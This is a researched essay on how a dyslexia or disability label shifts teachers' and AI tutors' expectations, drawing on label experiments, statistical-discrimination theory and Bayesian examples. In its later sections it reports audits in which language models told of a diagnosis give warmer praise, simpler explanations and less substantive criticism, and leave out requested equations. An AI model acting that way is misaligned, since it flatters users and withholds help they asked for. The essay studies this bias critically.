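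The evidence on particular diagnoses is also uneven. Of the 284 results in the meta-analysis, only eight concerned dyslexia and eight autism or Asperger's disorder. Most of the learning disability results used only that broad term, and many others used labels schools have since abandoned. The ADHD figure was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with either no effect or a moderate one.

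The effect is not universal either. Individual results ranged from −4.43 to +1.66, and the researchers estimated that about 82% of studies would find a negative effect. In a 1985 experiment, Rolison and Medway asked people how often a boy would beat the district average on his next 20 tests. Calling the boy "educable mentally retarded" lowered the forecasts, but saying he had a learning disability did not.

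### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

People relied on the label most when they had no other information. The average effect was −1.26 when participants received only a label, about three times as large as when they also read a description or watched a video. This agrees with the Pygmalion research, in which false information affected teachers mainly when they had just met their pupils. But a few extreme results account for much of the label-only figure. When the researchers removed the ten most extreme results from the whole analysis, the difference between a label alone and a label with a description was no longer significant.

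If the pattern is real, an IEP generator given little more than a disability category is at greater risk of expecting less of the student than a tutor given the whole letter. But people who had a description to read still judged the labelled child more harshly.

The meta-analysis found no clear evidence that training and experience protect professionals from label effects. The average effect was −0.43 for ordinary teachers and −0.39 for special education teachers. The effect was smaller for mental health workers, at −0.16, but the difference between them and everyone else could be due to chance. Some of these groups were small, with only 11 results for special education teachers, so the analysis may have missed some protective effect of expertise. Limited evidence suggests that practice with a rating method reduces label effects, which would fit what Fogel found about counting.

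Newer experiments found weaker effects. The average result dated from 1990, and the effect shrank by about 0.013 a year. If that trend had continued in a straight line, the effect would have reached roughly zero by the early 2020s. A straight line is a crude model of sixty years of changing attitudes, but the trend is a good reason not to treat −0.42 as the size of the effect today.

One explanation for the trend is that teachers have become better informed and less prejudiced. Another is that the early results were too large, because journals tend to publish striking findings and small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. The researchers' checks for this problem were inconclusive. The results were lopsided in the way that missing studies would produce, and two statistical tests confirmed the pattern, but a method that estimates how many studies are missing found none. The checks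 also assume that the results are independent, which was not true here.

A few extreme results do not account for the overall effect. The average was −0.39 without the two most extreme results and −0.34 without the ten most extreme. The researchers also handled incomplete reports cautiously. They counted a result as zero if it was reported as non-significant without figures, and left it out if it was reported as significant without usable figures.

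Half the experiments in this field had 77 participants or fewer, and an experiment of that size has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of −0.42. A single null result is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter.

### Recent experiments in Germany

In a recent German experiment, 152 trainee teachers read about a fourth-grade boy who had misspelt 30 words out of 50 and was then given special training. Some read that the boy had dyslexia, and others read that he had "reading and spelling difficulties". The first group expected him to make 20.2 errors after a year of training, and the second group expected 19.0, a difference of about one word in 50. The same experiment found no clear effect for dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic.

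This is one of the few clean tests of the dyslexia label, and the effect is small. The test also concerned spelling, which dyslexia does affect. The trainees did not judge the boy's reasoning, so the result does not show whether a teacher would expect a weaker argument from a dyslexic student.

Another experiment found no overall effect of a learning disability label on what 276 trainee teachers expected of a student with serious academic problems. In Germany, a learning disability diagnosis covers lasting difficulties in more than one subject, so it is broader than dyslexia.

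A newer study of 413 working teachers compared the older name for this condition, "learning disability", with its official replacement, "special learning needs". Neither name made the teachers see the student as less competent. But "learning disability" lowered some of their long-term expectations and led more of them to recommend a special school, while "special learning needs" made them more determined to help the student improve. The analysis grouped teachers partly by whether they remembered the diagnosis, which weakens the randomized comparison. If the finding holds up, teachers' expectations may depend on the wording of a label as well as on the condition it names.

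### Pity and praise after failure

Clark (1997), in *Teacher Response to Learning Disability*, studied reactions that seem kinder than low ratings and are harder to recognise as a disadvantage. Ninety-seven elementary school teachers in California read about eight boys who had just failed a test. The boys formed four pairs, matched on whether they had high or low ability and whether they usually worked hard. One boy in each pair received help from a "Resource Specialist", which Californian teachers associate with learning disabilities.

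The teachers chose feedback for each boy on a scale from five gold stars to five red ones. They also rated their anger and pity, and how likely the boy was to fail again. In three of the four pairs, they felt more pity for the boy with a learning disability, and in three they felt less anger toward him. In three, they also thought he was more likely to fail again.

The feedback differed most for the high-ability boys who did not work hard. Teachers gave red stars to the one without a disability and a few gold stars to the one with a disability, although both had failed the same test. Among hard-working boys with low ability, however, teachers rewarded the one without a disability slightly more.

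The forecasts are the most worrying result for the 14-year-old. High ability and hard work made teachers much more optimistic about boys without a disability but made little difference for boys with a learning disability, and the gap between the forecasts was clearest for the pair who were both able and hard-working. A student with dyslexia who argues well also shows evidence of ability, and a teacher who reacted this way would give it too little weight.

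Clark did not isolate the effect of a label, though. The descriptions never used the words "learning disability". A boy who needs specialist help probably does have more difficulty than one who doesn't, so some of the teachers' pessimism may have been reasonable. The teachers also reported what they would do with imaginary boys, and they might treat real students differently.

Researchers in Australia, Canada and Britain later adapted Clark's descriptions and found similar reactions. Woodcock and Vialle (2011), in *Are we exacerbating students' learning disabilities?*, surveyed 444 Australian trainee primary teachers and found that they saw students with learning disabilities as less able than their classmates. Other researchers have given similar descriptions to language models, with results covered in "What language models do when told of a diagnosis".

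### How kindness can signal low ability

Attribution theory, developed by the psychologist Bernard Weiner and others, explains why pity and pessimism go together. When a student fails, a teacher considers whether the cause lies within the student, whether it will last and whether the student can control it. If the cause seems to be lack of effort, the teacher gets angry because the student could have tried harder, but still has hope for the next test because effort can change. Low ability seems permanent and beyond the student's control, so the teacher pities the student and expects more failure. Clark's teachers reacted to a learning disability much as the theory predicts for low ability.

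Biological explanations of a disability might have a similar double effect. *Applying the mixed-blessings model and labeling theory to stigma in inclusive education* (2022) describes the idea that such explanations reduce blame, because nobody chooses their biology, but increase pessimism, because biology seems hard to change. In its experiment with 605 German student and trainee teachers, the supposed cause of a disability affected attitudes. The experiment could not measure what a diagnosis adds, because all the children in it had a disability.

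Students can infer from a teacher's reaction what the teacher thinks they are capable of. Clark summarises 1982 studies by Weiner and colleagues in which students took a teacher's anger after a failure as a sign that they could have done better, and pity as a sign that they could not. Praise after a failure may likewise lead a student to conclude that the teacher thinks they can do no better. Help that a student did not ask for can also lower self-esteem, since it suggests that the teacher doesn't expect the student to manage alone.

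If the 14-year-old knows the letter is weak and a teacher calls it wonderful, the student might well conclude that the teacher has a low opinion of their ability. They might well conclude the same if they asked for advice and the teacher wrote the missing paragraph for them. But a student who has not noticed the unanswered objection has no reason to doubt the praise.

Students can also notice special treatment more easily in a classroom, because they see how the teacher responds to their classmates. A student working alone with an AI tutor sees only their own feedback. They may be less likely to feel patronised, but also less likely to find out that they are being praised more easily than other students.

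Clark's experiment can't distinguish positive feedback bias from feedback withholding bias. Gold and red stars were on a single scale, so a teacher could not give both praise and criticism, as good teachers often do. A teacher who awarded three gold stars might still have gone through every mistake with the boy afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that teachers praise more easily in some cases, but only weak evidence that they would leave out useful criticism. Researchers would need to measure that by comparing the comments teachers write on the same essay when they are told of a diagnosis and when they are not.

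### Expectations in real schools

Experiments with imaginary students isolate the effect of the label but leave out what a teacher learns over months of lessons. *Stigma of a Label* (Shifrer, 2013) used a national survey of about 11,740 American adolescents to compare those whose schools had labelled them as learning disabled with those who had no label, controlling for social background, earlier achievement, attitudes and behaviour. Teachers were 82% less likely to expect the labelled students to earn a bachelor's degree. If that figure refers to odds, as is usual in studies of this kind, the gap in percentage points is smaller than 82% suggests. The labelled students' parents also expected less of them, and the students expected less of themselves.

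Lower expectations may also affect which courses students take. Shifrer (2016) found in *Stigma and Stratification Limiting the Math Course Progression of Adolescents* that labelled students progressed less far in mathematics. Earlier course placements accounted for part of the gap, and teachers' more negative expectations and explanations of the students' difficulties accounted for another part.

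The weakness of both studies is that schools do not assign diagnoses at random. Two students can have the same grades and test scores while one reads much more slowly, needs hours of help at home or took the test with extra time. A teacher may know these things even when a survey does not record them, and could reasonably consider them when making a prediction about college. The statistical comparison can adjust only for measured differences, so some of the apparent effect of the label may be due to the student's underlying difficulties.

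The surveys and the experiments have different weaknesses but point in the same direction, so it is likely that diagnostic labels sometimes lower teachers' expectations of students' academic futures. They are much weaker evidence about whether a teacher who has just read a good argument would think less of it on learning that its author is dyslexic.

### What a label can do for a student

A diagnosis can also keep a teacher from mistaking a student's difficulty for laziness. In Clark's experiment, teachers were angriest at the able boy who did not work hard and had no disability. A bright student with dyslexia who keeps writing "nesesary" can easily look lazy, but a teacher who knows about the dyslexia has a better explanation for the spelling and less reason to blame the student.

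Some experiments have found that labels make teachers more willing to support a child or more confident that they can help, and that labels help parents understand their child's problems. *Effects of Disability Labels on Students with Exceptionalities* (2012), a review by the West Virginia Department of Education, notes that labels can sometimes have mitigating effects, especially for students with dyslexia and high-functioning autism. After years of unexplained difficulty, a diagnosis may be a relief to a student who had assumed they were stupid, and to their parents.

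An ADHD label even seemed to raise expectations in one German experiment with 199 trainee teachers. They predicted fewer academic difficulties for a child with the diagnosis than for a child without it, perhaps because they assumed treatment would follow. But the labelled child was always seven and the unlabelled child always nine, and their descriptions also differed, so the label may not have caused the difference in predictions. The trainees also thought the labelled child's problems were more lasting and less under the child's control.

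Many school systems also require a diagnosis before they provide help. In Germany, students with dyslexia often get extra time in exams, while those with dyscalculia generally do not. A student may therefore need a label to get support, even though the label carries a risk of stigma. Researchers call this problem the dilemma of difference. An AI tutor can avoid imposing that choice by offering text-to-speech or shorter paragraphs to anyone who asks.

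Knowing a student's diagnosis can lead to both benefits and harms. A teacher who learns that the 14-year-old has dyslexia may stop blaming the student for the spelling, which is fair, but may also expect less of the argument. Whether this lower expectation is ever justified depends on what dyslexia predicts about a student's reasoning, and on how much that prediction should count once the teacher has read the letter.

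## When a diagnosis is fair evidence about a student

If students with dyslexia write weaker persuasive letters on average, a tutor that expects a weaker letter from the next dyslexic student may be right. Jussim's conclusion that teachers' expectations are mostly accurate gives this defence some support, as do comparisons of students' writing. In *Do children with reading difficulties experience writing difficulties?*, Graham, Aitken and colleagues (2020) pooled 87 studies that compared children with reading difficulties to others of the same age. Those with reading difficulties were 1.42 standard deviations behind in spelling, as one would expect, but also 0.95 behind in overall writing quality and 0.72 in organization. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.95 puts about 83% of these children below the average for their age.

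Reading difficulties include more than dyslexia, though, and many children who have them also have trouble with spoken language. *Beyond Spelling* (Oliv and Hallin, 2026) compared 16 Swedish students with dyslexia to 37 without, all aged 11 to 16, and excluded anyone with a diagnosed language disorder, autism, ADHD or intellectual disability. Each student explained a favourite game or sport aloud and, on a later day, in writing. The groups differed significantly only in spelling. Their explanations were similar in content, length and complexity, whether spoken or written.

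The sample is so small that if dyslexic students were 0.72 standard deviations behind, a simple comparison of the groups would miss the difference about a third of the time. All the students also had a planning sheet with eight topics to cover, which may have helped students who organize badly without one. The task was to explain football, which is easier than answering an objection.

Other results are less favourable. Oliv and Hallin describe an earlier Swedish study in which adolescents with reading and writing difficulties typed shorter, lower-quality persuasive texts than their classmates. *Reactivity of the triple task on writing processes and product* mentions high school students with dyslexia who made four times as many spelling errors as others and wrote texts with weaker structure and themes. Dyslexia therefore probably predicts somewhat weaker written work on average, but there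 is much less evidence that it predicts weaker reasoning.

### How much the label should count

An invented scale of skill at persuasive writing can help show what a lower average would justify. On this scale, students in general average 100 and diagnosed students average 90. The 10-point gap is close to the organization gap that Graham and colleagues found, which would be about 11 points here. The standard deviation is 15 in both groups, so about a quarter of the diagnosed students are better than the average student. One letter measures this skill imperfectly, because the topic may not suit the student or the student may be tired. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 10.

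The best estimate of a student's skill combines the student's work with the group average:

estimate = w × (average score of the student's work) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = 15² / (15² + 10²/n)

Here n is the number of pieces of work the tutor has seen. With one letter, w is 225/325, so the letter gets 69% of the weight and the group average gets 31%. This weighting comes from applying Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, to bell-shaped distributions. The table shows the estimates for two students whose work averages 110.

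| Pieces of work seen | Estimate without the label | Estimate with the label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 106.9 | 103.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 109.2 | 108.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 109.8 | 109.6 | 0.2 |

The difference would be the same for any score the two students shared. It shrinks quickly with more letters, which fits the label experiments, where the label had the most effect on people who had nothing else to go on. A diagnosis that includes general intellectual ability would matter for longer. If the gap between the groups were 40 points, the difference would be 12 points after one letter and 3 after five.

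All of this concerns the student's skill, which a tutor needs to know to predict the next letter or recommend a class. But the 14-year-old asked how to improve the letter about community service, and the tutor can see by reading it that it doesn't reply to the obvious objection. There is no measurement error for a group average to correct, so w is 1 and the diagnosis should count for nothing. Accurate averages can justify a slightly more cautious forecast, but the tutor should still point out the missing reply.

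A tutor might still leave out the advice because it predicts that a dyslexic student couldn't act on it. The averages are relevant to that prediction. But the student has just argued competently for a whole letter, and a three-point shift in the estimate is a poor reason not to mention the largest gap in the argument.

### Accurate on average, and still unfair to some

Economists call this kind of inference statistical discrimination. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines it as using a visible characteristic as a stand-in for a relevant one that the decision-maker can't see. The theory began with employers. In 1972 Edmund Phelps showed that an employer with no ill will would pay two applicants with the same test score differently if their groups differed in average skill.

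Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, denied that this was economic discrimination, because the employer pays each worker what the employer should expect that worker to produce, given the information available. They argued that since test scores are imperfect and one group really is more productive on average, equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against that group.

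Their algebra also shows which students lose out from this accuracy. If two students both have a true skill of 110, then after one letter each, the tutor's estimate will average 106.9 for the student without a diagnosis and 103.8 for the student with one. At a true skill of 90, the estimate for the diagnosed student is correct on average, while the estimate for the other averages 93.1, which is too high. The tutor is right about diagnosed students as a group, but it underestimates the able ones more than equally able classmates without a diagnosis. Many people object to such inferences however accurate they are ("When different treatment becomes discrimination" discusses that objection). In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude gave a person who reasoned this way the lowest possible rating for fairness every time.

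The defence also fails if the tutor has the averages wrong. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination and found that fewer than 7% examined whether people's beliefs about groups were accurate. In its hiring experiment, some participants answered questions and others, acting as employers, offered them wages after seeing their profiles. Employers offered Americans less than Indians because they believed Americans had done much worse, when the two groups had done equally well. After the employers learned the true averages, their offers moved in the right direction.

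A language model's associations with dyslexia may also be wrong. If the real gap were 10 points and a tutor acted as though it were 30, then after one letter the student would still be about 6 points worse off than the evidence justified.

### When the letter is a worse guide to one student's skill

The calculation assumes that a piece of work is equally informative whoever wrote it. Phelps also considered what happens when it isn't. Suppose both groups average 100, but the error in a dyslexic student's letter is 20 points instead of 10, perhaps because spelling gets in the way much more on some days than on others. The weight on the letter then falls from 0.69 to 0.36, so the label moves the estimate closer to the average. It lowers the estimate for an excellent letter that scores 120 from 113.8 to 107.2, and raises the estimate for a poor letter that scores 80 from 86.2 to 92.8.

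These gains and losses cancel out across the group, but not when places are limited. If an advanced English class takes everyone with an estimate above 110 after one letter, it will admit 21% of the students without a diagnosis and 13% of those with one, though the groups are equally skilled. Fang and Moro describe a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch with the same logic, in which scarce jobs go to the group whose members can show their ability more clearly.

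The letter may also consistently understate a dyslexic student's skill. According to *Writing proficiency in English as L2 in Spanish children with dyslexia*, concentrating on spelling takes time and mental effort away from composing, so dyslexic writers produce shorter and poorer texts. Aigner and Cain point out that a constant bias is easy to correct by adding the lost points back. If the effort of spelling costs dyslexic students 10 points, a letter that scores 100 is evidence of a skill of 110. The estimate for the dyslexic student is then 103.8, compared with 100 for an undiagnosed student with the same score, so the diagnosis raises the estimate even with a group average of 90.

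Without that correction, more letters won't help. Averaging reduces the error only if it varies from letter to letter. If twenty letters are all scored 10 points too low, their average will be too. Hearing the student argue aloud once could be more informative than reading another ten letters. The group average may also be too low, because if researchers measured it with written tests, the gap they found would include points lost to spelling.

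### Counting the spelling twice

A reader who sees "comunity" and "nesesary" in the letter may think slightly less of it, then slightly less again on learning that the student has dyslexia. If dyslexia lowers writing scores mainly through spelling, the reader has counted the same misspellings twice.

Suppose the student's argument deserves 110, but the reader takes off 10 points for spelling. Suppose too that diagnosed students argue as well as anyone else, and average 90 only because readers take 10 points off their letters in the same way. The correct estimate of the student's skill at arguing is 106.9, the same as for any other student whose argument deserves 110. A reader who puts the marked-down score of 100 and the group average of 90 into the formula gets 96.9, which is 10 points too low. The marked-down score accounts for 6.9 of those points, and using the diagnosed group's average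 accounts for the other 3.1.

The diagnostic label can only add information about things the reader can't already see. The reader can count the misspelled words in this letter without it. But one letter is a limited sample of anyone's spelling, so the label would be fair evidence about how many words the student will misspell next month.

Even a single deduction from the mark for argument because of misspellings is hard to defend. *Spelling Performance of Portuguese Children* reports that misspellings accounted for 12% of the variation in the quality of children's texts in second grade, 11% in fourth and 4% in sixth. English spelling is less regular than Portuguese and the student is older, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but they suggest that spelling is a poor guide to the rest of a text and becomes a worse one as children get older.

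### Whether language models weigh evidence this way

A tutor built on a language model doesn't normally work through a formula like this one, so it may give the label more or less weight than it deserves. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs on evidence in the prompt. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models overreacted to new data. That error would weaken the first impression and help a student whose letter is better than the label suggests.

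Long use may make this worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models could update in a roughly Bayesian way during games, but got worse at it as the interaction went on. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models were better at inferring what kind of user they had, but that taking part in a conversation biased them in the user's favour compared with observing the same evidence. That bias could lead to undeserved praise as easily as to fair treatment. However, card games and coin tosses are very different from a student's essay, and only tests with diagnoses can show how much weight a tutor gives them.

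### Why a low first guess can last

So far both students have done the same work, but a tutor also chooses the work, and it may set easier tasks for a student it expects little of. Both strong and weak students can do easy tasks, so the tutor learns little when a student does one well.

Suppose an easy task measures skill with an error of 30, compared with 10 for an ordinary task. After five easy tasks with identical results, the label still moves the tutor's estimate by 4.4 points, compared with 0.8 after five ordinary tasks. The tutor would need 45 easy tasks to reduce the difference to 0.8.

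The outcome is worse if only the diagnosed student gets the easy work. If two students both have a true skill of 110, the tutor's estimate averages 109 for the undiagnosed student after five ordinary tasks, but 101 for the diagnosed student after five easy ones. This 8-point gap arises even though the tutor applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step, and the lower estimate then seems to justify more easy work.

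Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, found the same trap in a model of hiring. The firms are unprejudiced and the groups are equally skilled, but firms learn to interpret applicants' qualifications only from the people they hire. If the early data happen to make a minority look less skilled than it is, firms stop hiring from it and never collect the evidence that would correct them. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation. A tutor is slightly better placed because it at least sees the student's easy work, but if that work is all spelling, the tutor learns nothing about how well the student argues.

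Their remedy is a temporary subsidy that encourages firms to hire from the minority until they have enough data to judge minority workers properly. A tutor could do something similar by giving every new student a few demanding tasks before it adjusts the difficulty.

In Kenneth Arrow's 1973 theory, the low estimate eventually becomes true. When employers believe that few members of a group have a skill, people in that group have less reason to learn it, so fewer do, even if the groups started out identical. Fang and Moro also describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers train in proportion to the weight employers put on their test results. With the weights from the earlier example, 0.36 and 0.69, workers whose scores are harder to interpret would invest about half as much in training. A student whose best letters barely change the next assignment also has less reason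 to work on them, though students don't write only to impress a tutor.

### Predicting a limit and choosing a starting point

Even an accurate average is weak evidence of how well a particular student could do with good teaching. On the invented scale, about one diagnosed student in eleven has a skill above 110. The scores also depend on the teaching and support students have had so far. A student who has never used dictation may write much better with it, and an average of earlier handwritten work would not show that.

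A diagnosis may be more useful for deciding which format or support to try first. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* (Pérez-Litago, Rojas-Guerra and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which children with dyslexia put fewer ideas into writing than their classmates but did equally well when they composed aloud. Adults with dyslexia often organize their texts as well as others, and differences tend to appear when the task is timed or demanding. A tutor could reasonably respond to "I have dyslexia" by offering dictation and suggesting that the student take as long as they need.

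Such a guess can be wrong too. In their own experiment, Pérez-Litago and colleagues compared 18 Spanish adults with dyslexia to 18 without. In English, a foreign language for all of them, the groups differed more in speech than in writing. The 14-year-old might also hate dictation. But the student can quickly turn down the offer, and the tutor hasn't made the argument any easier by offering.

### What a wrong guess costs

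The right level of difficulty depends on the tutor's estimate of what the student can do and on the harm done if that estimate is wrong. Work that is too easy deprives the student of practice, but a student who repeatedly fails at work that is too hard may learn nothing, decide that they are stupid and stop trying. For a student with dyslexia, the difficulty may lie outside the skill the task is meant to teach. If the assignment begins with four dense pages of sources, the student may spend the whole evening reading and never get to the argument. A tutor should take this into account even when it has high expectations of the student.

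After one letter, the tutor's uncertainty about a student's skill has a standard deviation of 8.3 points. If aiming too low does twice as much harm per point as aiming too high, the tutor should aim about 3.6 points above its best estimate. If aiming too high does twice as much harm, it should aim about 3.6 points below. For the dyslexic student with an estimate of 103.8, those targets are 107.4 and 100.3, and the gap between them is more than twice the effect of the label. But the same adjustment applies to everyone, so it justifies treating diagnosed students differently only if mistakes harm them more or less than they harm others. Another failure may hurt more after years of failing at spelling, which would favor aiming lower, but another easy worksheet may do more harm to a student who has had little else, which would favor aiming higher.

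Caution can put a group at a disadvantage even when its estimated average ability is the same as another's. Aigner and Cain show that employers who dislike uncertainty will pay less to a group whose test scores are less reliable, even though its members are just as able on average. Similarly, a tutor that sets easier work whenever it is unsure would do so more often for students whose writing is harder to interpret.

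Work that is too hard is also easier to notice than work that is too easy. A student who gets stuck will usually stop or complain, while a student whose work is too easy gets everything right and may be happy with the tutor. For a single exercise, it therefore makes sense to start with a question that is slightly too hard and have a hint ready. A hard question takes a few minutes, and the attempt gives the tutor better evidence than another easy success. Advice about an advanced English class needs more care, because a student can lose a whole term if the class is too hard. Before giving that advice, the tutor could ask to see four more pieces of writing, which in the invented example would reduce the effect of the diagnosis to less than a point.

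## What language models do when told of a diagnosis

The words "I have dyslexia" should change very little in a tutor's advice about the argument once the tutor has read the letter about community service. Counterfactual audits test whether models behave this way. Their labels range from "dyslexia" to "disabled", and their tasks range from commenting on essays to advising someone whether to go on a date, so some audits are much more relevant to the 14-year-old's case than others.

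### Comments on identical essays

The closest match is the audit by Tan and colleagues. Their 600 essays included both the letters about community service and arguments that a hill on Mars that looks like a face is a natural landform. They asked two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer GPT-4o) and two Meta models (the small Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B) to comment on each essay as a middle school English teacher. They then repeated the request with one sentence added: "The student has a learning disability designation." This produced 2,400 sets of comments with the label and 2,400 without it.

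To compare that much text, Tan and colleagues looked for words that were more common in one set than in the other. Suppose "shorter" appears 60 times in the labelled comments and 20 times in an equal amount of unlabelled ones. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.10. A rare word that appears three times in one set and once in the other has the same ratio, but that could easily be chance. The researchers therefore divided the logarithm by its standard error, which is roughly √(1/60 + 1/20) = 0.26 for the common word and √(1/3 + 1/1) = 1.15 for the rare one. The scores are 4.3 and 0.95, and a word needed a score beyond 1.96 to count as distinctive.

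The full method also adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sides, in proportion to its overall frequency, which pulls the ratios of rare words toward 1. Tan and colleagues ignored words that appeared fewer than 30 times and words about the essay topics. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words among those that stood out in more than one model.

Several of those 20 words are friendly encouragement, such as "great", "help", "try" and "let's". Others are used to request plainer writing, such as "shorter", "simpler", "easier" and "break down". The words that became rarer include "reasoning", "argument", "support" and "analysis", as well as "vague" and "abrupt", which a teacher might use to criticize a sentence.

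Excluding topic words and very common words, the 20 words made up 3.3% of the comments without the label and 6.6% with it. That doubling partly reflects the method, because Tan and colleagues chose the words for being more common in the same comments they then counted. Even if the added sentence had said that the student owned a dog, the share of the 20 words that rose most would have gone up. Which words rose is better evidence than how much they rose. The lists were also fairly stable. For labels about learning needs and motivation, 63% to 72% of the top words were the same for both assignments.

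Two comments illustrate the word counts. In a labelled comment, GPT-4o praised a "great start" and suggested writing more simply by splitting a sentence, to help readers who struggle with long ones. In an unlabelled comment, GPT-3.5 called "item" a vague word and asked the student to think further by explaining how community service makes a community feel safer. The comments concern different sentences, so they don't prove the pattern.

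These results don't settle whether the 14-year-old would still be told about the unanswered objection. "Counterargument" became rarer in comments for students labelled as English language learners, but it is not on the list of words that became rarer for students with learning disabilities. That list does include "argument", "reasoning" and "address", so comments about objections may well have become rarer too. Word counts can't show whether a model stopped mentioning a particular gap, though, and Tan and colleagues did not count how many problems each set of comments raised. They based their conclusion that students with a learning disability got less constructive criticism on reading comments as well as counting words. There is strong evidence that the manner of the feedback changed, but weaker evidence that it lost substance.

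The fourth premise, that the change reaches the student, seems fairly likely to hold here. The models addressed their comments to the student, often using "you" or "we", so the change would reach the student unless a teacher edited the comments first.

### Harder texts but simpler explanations

A tutor also has to decide how difficult an explanation should be. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested how language models do this, using two tasks. In the selection task, a model saw explanations of a subject at several levels and picked one for a student with a given characteristic, such as "neurodivergent". In the writing task, the model wrote the explanation itself. The researchers then estimated the school grade a reader would need to have reached to follow the explanation, by averaging three formulas based on word and sentence length.

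When GPT-4o chose among news articles written at three levels for English learners, it gave neurodivergent and physically disabled students harder articles than it gave neurotypical and able-bodied students. But when it wrote explanations, it made them simpler for disabled students.

The writing task is probably a better guide than the selection task to the level of ability a model assigns to a student. Weissburg and colleagues also tested both tasks with the labels "beginner", "average" and "expert". GPT-4o's written explanations became more difficult in that order, as they should, but in the selection task many models gave "expert" students easier texts than expected. A hard text selected for a disabled student is therefore not clear evidence of high expectations.

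Weissburg and colleagues summarize their results with two scores. Mean absolute bias is the average distance between each group's result and the average for comparable groups, such as all the disability labels. Maximum difference bias is the gap between the highest and lowest of those groups, and it was largest for income and disability. Neither score shows the direction of the bias, so a model that gave disabled students harder work could score as badly as one that gave them easier work.

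Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, used similar tasks with made-up profiles of 100 Indian and 100 American college students in science and mathematics. Each profile combined attributes such as income, gender and type of college, and described the student as either "disabled" or "able-bodied". The profiles included no diagnosis, grades or samples of work.

GPT-4o-mini's explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam had an average grade level of 11.57 for able-bodied American students and 10.70 for disabled American students. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, about the same as the average label effect in the experiments on people. With Indian profiles, it was 0.25 standard deviations.

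Another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the opposite pattern. On competition mathematics, it wrote slightly more difficult explanations for disabled Indian students, by 0.15 standard deviations. Gupta and colleagues suggest that its training focus on mathematical reasoning may be the reason. That is a guess based on only one such model, but the result shows that language models don't always simplify their explanations when a student is described as disabled.

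The disabled and able-bodied profiles could also differ in other ways, such as income, so this comparison isolates the effect of disability less well than sending the same essay twice. Gupta and colleagues therefore also changed one attribute at a time, and GPT-4o-mini still gave simpler explanations to disabled students. In another test, every invented student attended one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, which admit students through a highly competitive exam. Admission is much better evidence of ability in physics than the word "disabled" is, but GPT-4o-mini's explanations still averaged 10.70 for disabled students and 11.38 for the others.

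The study's most striking pair of explanations is about a lamp and a capacitor on an alternating current. The model Qwen wrote at grade 18.7 for a wealthy, able-bodied student from an elite institute and at grade 8.4 for a poor, disabled, rural student from a state college. The students differed in several ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to disability.

The more difficult explanation is not clearly better. It opens with a long sentence about the student's prestigious background, which raises the grade level without teaching any physics. Both explanations wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. Those two voltages peak at different moments, so the right answer is about 173 volts. The reading formulas measure only how the text is written, and a dyslexic student might want the same physics in shorter sentences.

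### Does the content survive?

*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simpler answers also leave things out. It put 500 questions from ten subjects, many at graduate level, to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without any mention of a disability and once after each of 26 different mentions. Ten of these were single sentences, including the one the 14-year-old adds, "I have dyslexia." In the other 16, the user first asked for practical help, such as a browser extension that reads a PDF aloud, and then asked the question in the same conversation.

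In one example, a user asks a model to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of a financial option. The model works through the derivation when this is the user's only question. When the user has first asked about screen reader settings, the model compares options to insurance, leaves out every equation and offers to explain the mathematics. But the user had already asked for the mathematics, and screen readers can read correctly formatted equations aloud.

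Upadhyay and colleagues call the extra work of asking again an "inclusion tax." The person who wanted the derivation can see that it is missing, but the 14-year-old doesn't know that the letter has an unanswered objection, so they can't ask the tutor to comment on it.

Not every mention of a disability had this effect. In another example, someone who codes by voice asks for help with a voice command and then asks how a class of blood pressure drugs works. The model's answer is as technical as the one it gives without the earlier message.

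The main content index measures what an answer loses after the disclosure, weighting mathematical notation at 45%, technical sentences at 30%, specialist terms at 15% and connecting words such as "therefore" at 10%. The average loss was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range of 0.30 to 0.39. Because this range excludes zero, Upadhyay and colleagues take it as evidence of an effect.

However, the range would exclude zero even if disclosure had no effect, because the index counts a loss when the second answer has less notation than the first but counts nothing when it has more. Suppose that by chance half of a model's second answers have 20% less notation and the other half have 20% more. The average amount of notation is unchanged, but the notation score is 0.10. The models generated one answer per condition, with some randomness, so part of the 0.34 must be chance variation.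 Comparing two answers to the same plain question would show how much.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their measure of lost sentences is conservative because it gives credit for any close paraphrase. This reasonably answers the worry that the measure overlooks reworded content, but it doesn't address ordinary variation between two answers. Their overall average of 0.695 for lost sentences is also hard to reconcile with their figures for the ten subjects, which average about 0.43.

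Reading level is better evidence because it can rise as well as fall. It dropped from grade 12.7 to grade 11.8, with a plausible range for the drop of 0.5 to 1.2 grades. This is very close to the gap of 0.87 that Gupta and colleagues found for American students. But each plain question opened a new conversation, while 16 of the 26 disclosures came in an earlier exchange about something else. A model may answer less formally in the middle of a conversation. Putting an exchange unrelated to disability before the plain questions would have tested this. The single-sentence disclosures avoid this problem and produced a smaller change.

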